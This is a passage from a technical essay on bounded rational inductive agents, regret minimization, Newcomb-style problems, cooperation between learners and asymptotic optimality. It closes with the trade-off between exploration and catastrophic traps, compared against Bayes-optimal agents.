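The auction takes more time to run than any single hypothesis in it, and Theorem 2 shows that no other design avoids this. Let **H** contain all hypotheses computable in time O(*g*(*t*)), and suppose that in infinitely many rounds the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1. Then no BRIA that covers **H** is computable in time O(*g*(*t*)).

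The proof assumes that such an agent exists and constructs a hypothesis that the agent fails to cover. The hypothesis runs the agent's program to find out what the agent will choose. If the agent has another option and the agent's estimate is below 1, the hypothesis recommends another option and promises 1. Otherwise it promises 0. In the bet on pi, for example, it recommends whichever option the agent doesn't take, the digit or the sure payment.

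This hypothesis runs as fast as the agent, up to a constant factor, so it belongs to **H**. The agent rejects it infinitely often but never follows its advice in the rounds where it promises 1. Tests in the other rounds cannot give the hypothesis a negative record, because it promises 0 there and no reward is lower. The promise of 1 may be absurd, but the agent has no evidence against it and so fails to cover the hypothesis.

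A BRIA that covers all O(*g*(*t*)) hypotheses therefore has to exceed that time limit, but by Theorem 1 the extra factor *q*(*t*) can grow extremely slowly. For example, it could be log₂(log₂ *t*), which is 4 in round 65,536 and reaches 5 only after more than four billion rounds. The agent keeps this factor small by postponing almost all of its hypotheses. If it ran a thousand equally slow hypotheses in every round, the auction would take about a thousand times as long as it would with one.

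Bounded optimality has no such gap, because a bounded optimal program is the best of the programs its machine can run. Asymptotic bounded optimality allows the agent a better machine than its competitors have, but only by a fixed factor *k*. No fixed factor is enough for a BRIA that covers all O(*g*(*t*)) hypotheses, because O(*g*(*t*)) already includes every constant multiple of *g*(*t*).

Memory raises a similar problem for the auction. If **H** is the set of all 8-megabyte programs, the auction eventually has to store a wealth for each of them, which takes far more memory than an 8-megabyte machine has. To run the auction on a given machine, a designer must therefore limit **H** to hypotheses that need only part of the machine's time and memory. This excludes the best program for the machine if that program needs all of the machine's time and memory.

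## Regret, and payoffs that depend on the agent's own choice

A BRIA learns only from the rewards it receives and doesn't need to know what reward another option would have given. Most research on repeated choice uses that information to measure an agent by its *regret*, the reward that a comparison rule would have earned minus the reward that the agent earned.

### Regret against a set of experts

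Researchers usually call the comparison rules *experts*. An expert recommends an option in each round, like a hypothesis in the BRIA theory, but promises nothing. If x_t(*i*) is the reward attached to the option that expert *i* recommends in round *t*, the agent's regret against that expert after *T* rounds is

R_T(*i*) = Σ (x_t(*i*) − r_t), summed over rounds 1 to *T*.

An agent is *Hannan consistent* if R_T(*i*)/*T* falls to zero or below in the limit for every expert in the set.

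How quickly regret can fall depends on what the agent sees. With *full information*, it learns after each round how every expert did. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a regret bound for forecasts in this setting. Suppose a forecaster loses −ln *q* when an event it gave probability *q* happens. If it starts with trust π in an expert and updates by Bayes' rule, its total loss never exceeds the expert's by more than ln(1/π). This is because its mixed forecast gives any series of events at least π times the probability that the expert gives it. With 1,000 equally trusted experts, the excess is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, after any number of rounds.

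Regret in rewards can be larger. A method called Hedge follows each expert with a probability proportional to e^(η*G*_i), where *G*_i is what expert *i* would have earned so far and η is a small positive number. With *N* experts, these weights add up to *N* at the start. In a round where the agent's expected reward is *g*, their sum grows by a factor of at most 1 + (e^η − 1)*g*, which is no more than e^((e^η − 1)*g*). At the end, the sum is at least as large as the best expert's weight. If the best expert would have earned *G*\* in total and the agent's expected total is *G*, then

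η*G*\* ≤ ln *N* + (e^η − 1)*G*.

For 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.04, the expected regret is at most about 368, or 0.037 per round.

With *bandit feedback*, the agent sees only the reward of the option it takes. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote a regret bound of √(7*Tk* ln *k*) for the Exp3 algorithm with *k* options and *T* rounds. For two options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 312. If the agent treats 1,000 experts as separate options, the bound is about 22,000, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 10,000.

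An agent can do much better if the 1,000 experts choose between only two options, since each reward then tests every expert that recommended the option taken. Exp4, the algorithm that Oesterheld and colleagues mention for this setting, exploits this. In a simple version, the agent divides the loss it sees (1 minus the reward) by the probability with which it took the option. It charges the result to every expert that recommended this option and charges the others nothing. These estimates are correct on average but vary more than full information would. With *K* options, an argument like the one for Hedge limits the expected regret to

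ln *N*/η + η*KT*/2.

For *K* = 2 and the best choice of η, this is about 526, or 0.053 per round.

All these bounds hold after a finite number of rounds, whereas the BRIA criterion sets no limit on what an agent may lose in its first 10,000 rounds. But the bounds for rewards assume that the agent chooses at random and that the environment can't foresee the outcome.

### An offer that pays only if the agent refuses it

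Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption in a problem they call the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*. The agent chooses between a sure option, which pays 1/2, and a contrary option, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option on this problem and 0 otherwise. The environment can determine the program's choice by running it in advance.

No logically omniscient agent can choose optimally here, because it would know what its own program chooses, and the optimal choice would always be the other option. If the program chooses the sure option, the contrary option yields 1 and is better. If the program chooses the contrary option, that option yields 0 and the sure option is better.

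Every deterministic agent also has a regret of 1/2 relative to the better option in each round. If it takes the sure option, it earns 1/2, but the contrary option would have paid 1. If it takes the contrary option, it earns 0, but the sure option would have paid 1/2.

Hannan consistency compares the agent with fixed experts, which is less demanding, but it is still out of reach. Take just two experts, one that always recommends the sure option and one that always recommends the contrary option. If the agent takes the sure option in a share *q* of the rounds, it earns *q*/2 on average, while the experts would have earned 1/2 and *q*. Its average regret against the better expert is therefore

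max(1/2, *q*) − *q*/2,

which is never below 1/4. It reaches 1/4 at *q* = 1/2, where the agent earns only 0.25 a round. An agent that always takes the sure option has twice the regret and twice the reward.

A BRIA learns to take the sure option, which pays 1/2. Because that payoff is guaranteed, Theorem 3 implies that the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average in the limit. The contrary option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the sure option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The payoff of 1 doesn't affect this result, because the agent never receives it.

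An agent can reason wrongly about options it will not take even in simpler problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by searching for proofs of what it would get from each. In one version, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, because it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. The claim about the $10 is true because the agent does not take the $10, and formal logic counts a conditional as true when its "if" clause is false. Löb's theorem makes the claim provable even though the reasoning is circular. More thought doesn't correct the mistake, but taking the $10 would show the agent what it yields.

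### What random choice changes

Suppose the agent can toss a coin that the environment cannot predict. In the adversarial offer, the environment must then guess whether the agent will refuse the contrary option. If it guesses refusal half the time, both options pay 1/2 on average, and an agent that tosses a fair coin has no regret on average. If it guesses refusal more often, the contrary option pays more, and an algorithm such as Exp4 shifts towards that option. Hannan consistency becomes achievable, and since one expert always earns 1/2, a Hannan-consistent agent earns at least 1/2 on average.

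According to *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026), an agent with an accurate model of a random process has no expected regret if it takes the best option given its forecasts. But its choices are deterministic, so this method cannot guarantee low regret against an adversary. The paper proposes adding noise to the agent's response to fix this.

Oesterheld and colleagues admit that artificial agents can almost always randomize in practice. To predict such an agent, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of its machine, and every random input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. Oesterheld and colleagues still don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on this, because they want it to assume as little as possible about the decision problems, and they can imagine agents with no independent source of randomness. They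 think it would be odd for a theory of learning to hold only because such cases are currently rare.

This objection reflects a preference about theories, and a designer whose agent has a random number generator may not share it. Their other objection would still matter to that designer, because minimizing regret may require an agent to minimize its reward even when it can randomize.

### When less regret means less reward

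The example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the original, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

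In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the environment knows the probability *p* with which the agent takes option 1, but not how the agent's coin will land. Option 1 pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and option 2 pays *p*/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward is

1/4 + *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) · *p*/4.

Its expected regret against always taking option 2 is the amount *p*/4 that it misses whenever it takes option 1, multiplied by the probability *p* of doing so:

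*p* · *p*/4 = *p*²/4.

| Probability of option 1 | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both quantities rise with *p*. A Hannan consistent agent must therefore take option 2 nearly all the time and earn about 1/4, although an agent that always takes option 1 earns 3/4.

A defender of regret could say that this is correct, because according to causal decision theory an agent should consider only what its choice brings about. The payoffs are already fixed when the agent acts, and option 2 never pays less than option 1. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, so Oesterheld and colleagues add a case that avoids the dispute. In it, both options pay 1/4 + *p*/2, so every agent has zero regret. But an agent that always takes option 1 earns 3/4, while one that always takes option 2 earns 1/4. Minimizing regret gives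 no reason to prefer the first agent, even though its choices are consistent with causal decision theory.

A deterministic BRIA learns to take option 1 in both versions. Whenever it does, *p* is 1 and the option pays 3/4, so a hypothesis that promises 3/4 for option 1 is always correct.

Random tests weaken this guarantee. If an agent takes option 1 only as an experiment, with probability 1/100, the option pays 0.255. The hypothesis that promises 3/4 then falls short by about 0.5 per test, and the agent may reject it forever. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with an applicant for a security guard job, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. An applicant that steals only as a rare random experiment might get away with it, because the interviewer may not foresee a single theft or may not think it worth punishing. The experiment would make theft look profitable, but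 an applicant that planned to steal regularly would not get the job.

### Regret that includes the environment's reaction

Arora and colleagues argue that regret relies on a faulty comparison when the environment reacts to the agent's earlier choices. Under the usual definition, the agent's reward is compared with the reward the expert's option would have given in each round, with the agent's own earlier choices held fixed. This assumes that an agent could follow the expert while the environment reacted to a different set of choices, which is impossible. An agent can also keep its regret low by reducing the rewards available to the experts. If some action causes every option to give no reward in the next round, an agent that repeats the action gets almost no reward and has almost no regret.

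They propose *policy regret*, which compares the agent's reward with what the expert would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start. If u_t gives the reward in round *t* as a function of all the choices so far, the policy regret against always choosing *y* is

Σ u_t(*y*, …, *y*) − Σ u_t(c_1, …, c_t), summed over rounds 1 to *T*,

where c_1, …, c_t are the agent's actual choices.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment. For any option that an agent chooses with positive probability in the first round, there is an environment that gives zero payoff in every later round to agents that started with that option. The agent's expected policy regret then grows in proportion to *T*, while its ordinary regret is zero.

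Arora and colleagues have a positive result for environments that remember only the last *m* choices. The agent groups the rounds into batches, repeats one option throughout each batch, and gives its learning algorithm only the batch's average result. After the first *m* rounds of a batch, the environment reacts as if the agent had always chosen that option. For batches of length *b*, longer than *m*, the policy regret is at most

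*b* · R(*T*/*b*) + *Tm*/*b* + *b*,

where R(*n*) is the learning algorithm's ordinary regret bound for *n* rounds. With Exp3, two options, *m* = 1, 10,000 rounds and batches of 10, the limit is about 1,995, or 0.2 per round. This is more than six times Exp3's bound of 312 for ordinary regret.

Their definition lets payoffs depend on the agent's choices but not on its probabilities, so it doesn't strictly cover the Newcomb variant. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a version that fits better, comparing the agent's reward with what the best fixed policy would earn once the opponent had settled on its response to that policy. In the Newcomb variant, the best policy always takes option 1 and earns 3/4 per round, so an agent that follows it has no policy regret. An agent that always takes option 2 has a policy regret of 1/2 per round.

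Batches would even help an agent learn this. Suppose *p* is the probability that the agent chooses option 1, given everything it has done so far. Only the first choice in a batch is random. The agent is certain to repeat that choice in the other nine rounds, so in those rounds option 1 pays 3/4 and option 2 pays 1/4. Whatever happens in the first round, option 1 averages at least 0.70 over the batch and option 2 at most 0.325. An algorithm that minimizes ordinary regret over batches would therefore learn to take option 1.

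So the Newcomb variant is an objection to ordinary regret, but not to every standard that compares an agent with experts. Policy regret, however, lacks ordinary regret's main attraction, a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how the environment reacts. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) raises a related concern about economic models. Low ordinary regret is a meaningful goal when payoffs don't respond to the learner's behaviour. When payoffs do respond, people may have good reason not to minimize regret, so economists who model them as doing so are making a substantive assumption.

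Another approach avoids asking what an untaken option would have paid. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, let a model assign each action a set of probability distributions over results. The environment may pick any distribution from the set in each round, and may react to the agent's past. The value of an action is its worst expected reward over the set, and regret is the shortfall from the action with the highest such value:

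*T* · max_a min_μ E_μ[reward of *a*] − (the agent's expected total reward).

In the adversarial offer, if the model allows the contrary option any payoff from 0 to 1, that option has a value of 0, so the sure option is best. An agent that always takes the sure option has zero regret, even if it is deterministic. This resembles the BRIA guarantee for options with a known minimum payoff, but the guarantee is weak when that minimum is low. In the Newcomb variant, if the agent knows only that option 1 has a payoff between 1/4 and 3/4 and option 2 has one between 1/4 and 1, both options have a value of 1/4. Always taking option 2 then meets the standard.

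An agent can do better if its model includes how payoffs depend on its policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a small agent of this kind on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque one holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy and is right with a given probability. The agent calculates the expected reward of each policy and takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor is more than 55% accurate. At 90% accuracy, this earns $9 on average, compared with $2 for taking both boxes. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy beforehand, so it had nothing to learn.

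Learning may be harder. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others that learners which estimate the value of each action can settle only on *ratifiable* policies. These are policies that still look best once the environment has responded to them. In the Newcomb variant, always taking option 1 is not ratifiable, because switching to option 2 would then pay 1 instead of 3/4.

### Cooperation between two learners

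Other players are the most common reason payoffs depend on an agent's own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates accumulates regret in every round, because defecting would have earned more. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two players who minimize ordinary regret both end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players who use tit for tat earn 0.6 each, but their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

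Liu and colleagues define *repeated policy regret*, which compares a player's result with what another strategy would have earned if the opponents had reacted to it. By this measure, the regret per round of two tit-for-tat players goes to zero. Like Arora and colleagues, they find that some opponents make low regret impossible, so they limit how strongly strategies may depend on the past.

BRIAs can also cooperate, even though they consider only the current round and so don't fear retaliation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, game theorists' name for a result showing that very many outcomes are possible. For any mix of outcomes that gives each player more than the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed action, there are two BRIAs whose play settles arbitrarily close to that mix. Conversely, a BRIA that covers at least the simplest hypotheses always earns at least that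 guaranteed amount in the limit.

Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Following Oesterheld and colleagues' proof, let both players always estimate a payoff of 0.5 and share a random schedule that no hypothesis can predict. In 90% of rounds, both cooperate and test no hypotheses. In each of the other rounds, one player takes one of its two actions and tests every hypothesis that recommends that action and promises more than 0.5. The other player defects, which gives the testing player the lowest payoff available for that action.

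Both agents earn at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on average, so they do not overestimate. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 0.8 earns 0.2 in its tests, because the other player is also defecting. Each test lowers its record by 0.6, so the agent may keep rejecting it. Both agents therefore satisfy the BRIA criterion while cooperating in at least 90% of rounds.

These tests are heavily biased. Defecting would have earned the promised 0.8 in the rounds when both players cooperate, but neither agent ever tests defection in those rounds. The proof relies on the criterion letting an agent choose its test rounds. It shows that BRIAs can cooperate, but not that they will learn to. The same theorem allows two BRIAs to defect together in about 95% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, earning 0.22 each. The BRIA criterion thus permits cooperation, which Hannan consistency excludes in this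 game, but it also permits much worse outcomes.

### When the environment predicts the designer

Bounded optimality easily handles environments that predict a program's choice, because it compares whole programs. In the adversarial offer, a program that takes the sure option earns 1/2 and one that takes the contrary option earns 0, so the best deterministic program takes the sure option. In the Newcomb variant, the best program always takes option 1. Russell and Subramanian's environments react only to what an agent does, so one has to extend their definition to environments that react to the program itself. The extended definition still compares programs in the same way.

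Comparing programs can give better results than learning from each choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card, her best choice is to show it, because she then loses nothing. But if she always does so, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents per game. If she never shows a card, and Bob knows this, he always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents per game.

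A designer who evaluates Alice's program as a whole would have her hide every card. But a BRIA in Alice's place can't keep rejecting the advice to show low cards, because following it always gives the promised perfect result.

However, a bounded agent cannot always choose its whole program in advance. Demski and Garrabrant discuss *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. They object that this makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, while a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along. They also doubt that looking at the problem from outside explains how an agent decides. To compare different agents in the same problem, one must already have separated the agent from the rest of the world, and they think that separation is most of what needs explaining.

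Oesterheld and colleagues add that the designer may be predictable too. Suppose a designer has to install one of two programs. Program A earns 1/2. Program B earns 1 if a predictor expected the designer to install A, and 0 otherwise. If the designer installs A and the predictor foresaw this, B would have earned 1. If the designer installs B and the predictor foresaw this, B earns 0 and A would have earned 1/2. For any fixed prediction one of the programs is best, but a designer whose choice is predicted correctly always installs the other.

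Evaluating the designer's own method of choosing, and concluding that a designer who installs A does better than one who installs B, only moves the choice up a level, because a predictor may anticipate the designer's choice too. This matters little for human designers, since nobody can run a programmer in advance the way one can run a program. It matters more when the designer is itself a program whose code others can read.

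## What a guarantee about the limit leaves open

A standard of rationality that permits choices no sensible agent would make is incomplete and needs further requirements. If it requires such choices, it is mistaken, at least for the problems where it does so. Long-run standards face both objections.

### A million foolish choices

If a BRIA's choices affect neither its later options nor their payoffs, we can replace its choices and estimates in the first million rounds with any others, and it will still be a BRIA as long as the later ones stay the same.

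In each round, the overestimate e_t − r_t lies between −1 and 1, so the replacement changes it by at most 2. Over a million rounds, the sum changes by at most 2 million, so the average after *T* rounds changes by at most 2,000,000/*T*. This bound is 0.001 after two billion rounds and goes to 0 as *T* grows.

The agent also still covers every hypothesis. It may reject a hypothesis in up to a million more rounds, but a finite number of rejections remains finite. If it rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, we can drop the first million rounds from the test set. Each test changes the record by at most 1, so this shifts the record by at most a million, and a record that went to minus infinity still does.

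An agent could thus bet on a million unpredictable digits of pi and still meet the criterion. For example, a program could choose arbitrarily for a million rounds and then start the auction among its hypotheses. The auction produces a BRIA for any sequence of problems, including one that begins late, so this program is a BRIA even if its early choices ruin its later options.

The same difficulty arises in the debate about induction, which Hans Reichenbach defended in the 1930s with an argument about the limit. To estimate the share of 1s in an endless binary sequence, his rule uses the share among the digits seen so far. If that share approaches a limit, the estimates eventually come within any chosen margin of it and stay there. If there is no limit, no rule could find one, so Reichenbach's rule succeeds whenever any rule can. The BRIA criterion has a similar appeal. If some hypothesis reliably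 delivers the rewards it promises, the agent will eventually earn at least that much, and the criterion does not assume that the future will resemble the past.

Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach's, objected that countless other rules also converge. One adds 1/*n* to the observed share after *n* digits. Another gives 0.9 for the first million digits and then switches to the observed share. For any digits seen so far and any number we choose, some convergent rule gives that number as its current estimate. Salmon looked for further requirements, such as that the estimates for all possible outcomes add up to 1. This requirement excludes a rule that adds 1/*n* to the shares of both ones and zeros, but not one that starts with 0.9 for ones and 0.1 for zeros.

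Kevin Kelly proposed a stricter criterion of success. Suppose the question is whether every digit in a sequence is 0. Anna answers "yes" until a 1 appears, and "no" from then on. Ben starts with "no", changes to "yes" if the first million digits are all 0, and returns to "no" if a 1 appears later. Both end up with the right answer whatever the digits are. Anna changes her mind at most once, but Ben may change his twice. Kelly counts unnecessary changes of mind against a method, so he would reject Ben's. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) uses this idea to define an inductive reason for belief. Roughly, an agent has such a reason if the belief is part of a method that settles the question with as few changes of mind as possible, and with no more than the agent is willing to make.

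Hanti Lin has compared ways of converging to the truth, looking for one that is achievable but also constrains an inquirer in the short run. One condition he considers is that the inquirer never give up the truth after finding it. Anna meets this condition, but Ben violates it if the first 1 is the two-millionth digit, because he starts with the truth, abandons it after a million zeros, and returns to it a million digits later.

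These criteria show that a standard for convergence can also constrain early answers, but they do not directly determine how an agent should make its first bet on pi. An agent that estimates the share of ones keeps revising its estimate, so counting changes of mind does not single out even odds. Kelly's criterion also lets inquirers withhold an answer for as long as they like, whereas an agent in the BRIA theory must choose in every round.

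The BRIA criterion therefore permits early foolishness but does not require it. The rules of probability also permit foolish starting odds, and people usually conclude that those rules do not cover everything that matters in a belief, not that they are wrong.

### How long a good hypothesis may wait

An agent that starts its auction at once may still take a very long time to learn, because a hypothesis that has not yet won can bid no more than the total of its allowances so far. Oesterheld and colleagues do not calculate how long a good hypothesis might have to wait, but we can easily do so from the allowance they suggest, 1/(*n* · *i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*.

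After *N* rounds, hypothesis 10 has received

(1/100) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*) ≈ (ln *N* + 0.58)/100.

The agent can back a promise of 1 from allowances alone only once the sum in brackets reaches 100, which takes about e^99 rounds, or some 10^43. At 10^18 decisions a second, that would take more than ten million times the age of the universe.

Less wealth may be enough to win. Suppose hypothesis 10 uses an unknown shortcut to predict the digits of pi, and recommends the digit and promises 1 whenever the digit is 1. If its main rival bids 0.6 for the sure payment, hypothesis 10 first wins when its wealth passes 0.6. The reward of 1 then raises its wealth to 1, and it can pay for its own bids from then on. Until its first win, the agent earns 0.6 per round instead of the 0.8 it could average.

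An allowance of 1/(*i*² · √*n*) also satisfies the conditions for the auction. It supports hypotheses much sooner, but the bound on the agent's average overestimation shrinks more slowly.

| | Allowance 1/(*n* · *i*²) | Allowance 1/(*i*² · √*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds until hypothesis 10 can back a promise of 1 | about 10^43 | about 2,600 |
| Rounds until hypothesis 10 can outbid 0.6 | about 6 × 10^25 | about 950 |
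| Bound on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| Bound on average overestimation after 1,000,000 rounds | 0.00002 | 0.003 |

Even with the larger allowance, hypothesis 1,000 needs about 90 billion rounds to collect 0.6, and after a million rounds only the first 57 hypotheses have received that much. The order of the list therefore matters much as a prior does. A designer who wants the agent to learn quickly has to put the most promising hypotheses first, which requires a judgment about the problems the agent will face.

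The designer can also give hypotheses some wealth at the start, since Oesterheld and colleagues set it to 0 only as an example. If each of 1,000 hypotheses starts with a wealth of 1, all of them can bid their full promises from the first round. This adds at most 1,000 to the total overestimation, or an average of 0.001 per round over a million rounds. Giving every hypothesis a wealth of 1 does not work for an infinite list, because the total starting wealth would be infinite.

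The long wait thus results from one choice of allowances, and not every BRIA has it. But the criterion permits a wait of 10^25 rounds as well as one of 950, so anyone who cares about the difference needs a further requirement. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) acknowledge a similar limitation of their own long-run standards. They call asymptotic behaviour mathematically pleasant to work with, but note that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour.

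### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

In the cases so far, a slow learner lost reward only while it was learning. In some environments, one early mistake also reduces all later rewards. Kosoy (2019) gives a minimal example of such a *trap* in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. An agent receives a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it receives 0 forever. A second environment is the same, but with *a* and *b* swapped.

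An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to act before it can learn anything. If it takes *a* with probability *p*, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second. So in at least one environment it loses at least half of the available reward on average, however long it lives.

Lattimore and Hutter define two standards that do not count such a loss. Let V\*(h_t) be the highest value that any policy could achieve after the history h_t, the record of everything up to round *t*. Let V(h_t) be the value of the agent's own policy from that point. These values are weighted averages of all future rewards, with weights that become smaller for the distant future. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if

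V\*(h_t) − V(h_t) → 0

in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this difference over the rounds so far goes to 0. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from where it now stands. Once an agent has fallen into Kosoy's trap, the best possible value and its own value are both 0, so it counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can lead itself into an inescapable "hell" and still count as optimal under their definitions, and they consider this unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

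Even these lenient standards are hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, across all computable deterministic environments, no deterministic agent with computable weights is strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But then there is another environment in which a long enough run of "down" would unlock a reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this reward because the two environments look identical to it.

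They also prove that no computable deterministic agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal. The environment can run the agent's program, give a reward of 0 for the action it chooses, and give a reward of 1 for any other. This resembles the adversarial offer, but a BRIA avoids the problem because it doesn't have to match rewards that no one making its actual choices could receive.

Whether an uncomputable agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal depends on how far ahead it looks. If the weights fall by a constant percentage each round, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that is. It acts on the first environment in a list that fits its experience, and explores at random times in longer and longer bursts. But if the weight of round *k* is 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), no such agent exists, because an agent with those weights looks further ahead over time and would have to give up too much reward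 in the bursts of exploration it needs.

Random choice removes the first of these obstacles. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) present an agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its probability of exploring goes to 0 but always stays positive. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* in round *t* explores more and more rarely but never stops.

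### Exploring until something goes wrong

The same three researchers, Cohen, Catt and Hutter, then showed a drawback of this success in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). They assume that no course of action in the agent's environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, and from this they prove that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it.

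Suppose the event is the agent's own destruction. It is accessible if recognizable opportunities keep recurring in which some fixed course of action would destroy the agent with at least a certain probability. The agent must then either be destroyed or lose every such opportunity. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer harm itself has lost much of its power to act. An example is a person in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen. They add that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself.

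The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it has tried some course of action 50 times without success. Some computable environment is consistent with everything it has seen, but gives maximal reward forever after the 51st attempt. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment must therefore eventually try again, and the same argument applies after each further failure. If each attempt at something dangerous destroys the agent with probability at least 0.01, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000, and that chance goes to 0 as the attempts continue. A slightly weaker theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

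BRIAs face the same problem. Suppose that in every round the agent can press a red button or take a safe 0.6. If it ever presses the button, every option pays 0 from then on. Let **H** contain a hypothesis that always recommends the button and promises 1. An agent that never presses the button earns 0.6 per round, so its estimates must not average more than 0.6. It must therefore estimate less than 1 in infinitely many rounds, and it rejects the hypothesis in each of them. But it can test the hypothesis only by pressing the button, so it has no evidence to justify the rejections.

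An agent that never presses the button is thus not a BRIA. The auction produces a BRIA, so it must eventually press the button, and it continues to meet the criterion while earning nothing. Because the criterion requires a disaster in this environment that a sensible agent would avoid, the criterion can't be a requirement of rationality for every kind of environment.

A defender could limit the standard to environments without traps, such as a series of bets that arrive whatever the agent does. The argument against the standard does not apply there, because a bad test loses the agent at most one round's reward. The designer could instead exclude from **H** any hypotheses that recommend pressing the button, but would then have to know beforehand that the button is dangerous.

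### Relying on a prior instead

The main rival to asymptotic optimality is *Bayes-optimality*. The agent starts with a prior, which gives each possible environment ν a probability w(ν), and follows the policy π that maximizes

Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν,

where V(π, ν) is the value of the policy in that environment from the first round on. Suppose the agent gives a probability *q* to the red button paying 1 forever, and otherwise expects it to pay 0 forever. Pressing the button has an expected value of *q*, compared with 0.6 for leaving it alone, so the agent presses it only if *q* is above 0.6.

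A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore never find out what it is missing. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can take a safe action worth 1/2 or a risky one. The risky action pays 0 before some unknown round and 1 from that round on. The prior gives a probability of 1/2 to the risky action never paying, and 1/4 to its paying from the very beginning. Each round has 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Trying the risky action at the beginning, and going back to the safe one if it fails, is worth

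0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But suppose the agent tries the action again in round 100 and receives 0. The probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. A further attempt is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again. If the action begins to pay in round 200, the agent will miss half of the available reward forever.

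Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI, an idealized Bayes-optimal agent whose prior includes every computable environment, can stop exploring and so fails to be even weakly asymptotically optimal. Marcus Hutter, who designed AIXI, had conjectured the opposite. Given their theorem about exploration, Cohen and colleagues now find it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

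The two standards thus conflict, and in a dangerous environment Bayes-optimality is the better guide if the prior is reasonably good. But it cannot make up for a lack of knowledge. In Kosoy's pair of environments, an agent that considers both equally likely expects to lose half the reward whichever action it takes first. Bayes-optimality is also a one-shot standard, and its verdict again depends on how probable each problem is. Oesterheld and colleagues add that Bayesian updating and Bayes-optimal choice are feasible only if the environment is small or highly structured. A bounded agent would usually have to settle for the best program its machine can run, which returns us to bounded optimality.

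### Environments that an agent can learn

Kosoy keeps a long-run standard but restricts the environments to which it applies. Her measure of regret compares the agent's rewards with those of the best policy from the first round onward, so it counts everything lost in a trap. Suppose the weight of a reward is multiplied by γ each round. A class of environments is *learnable* if some policy's regret, as a share of the total weight, goes to 0 in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1. A γ closer to 1 means that the agent cares more about the distant future, not that it has been running longer.

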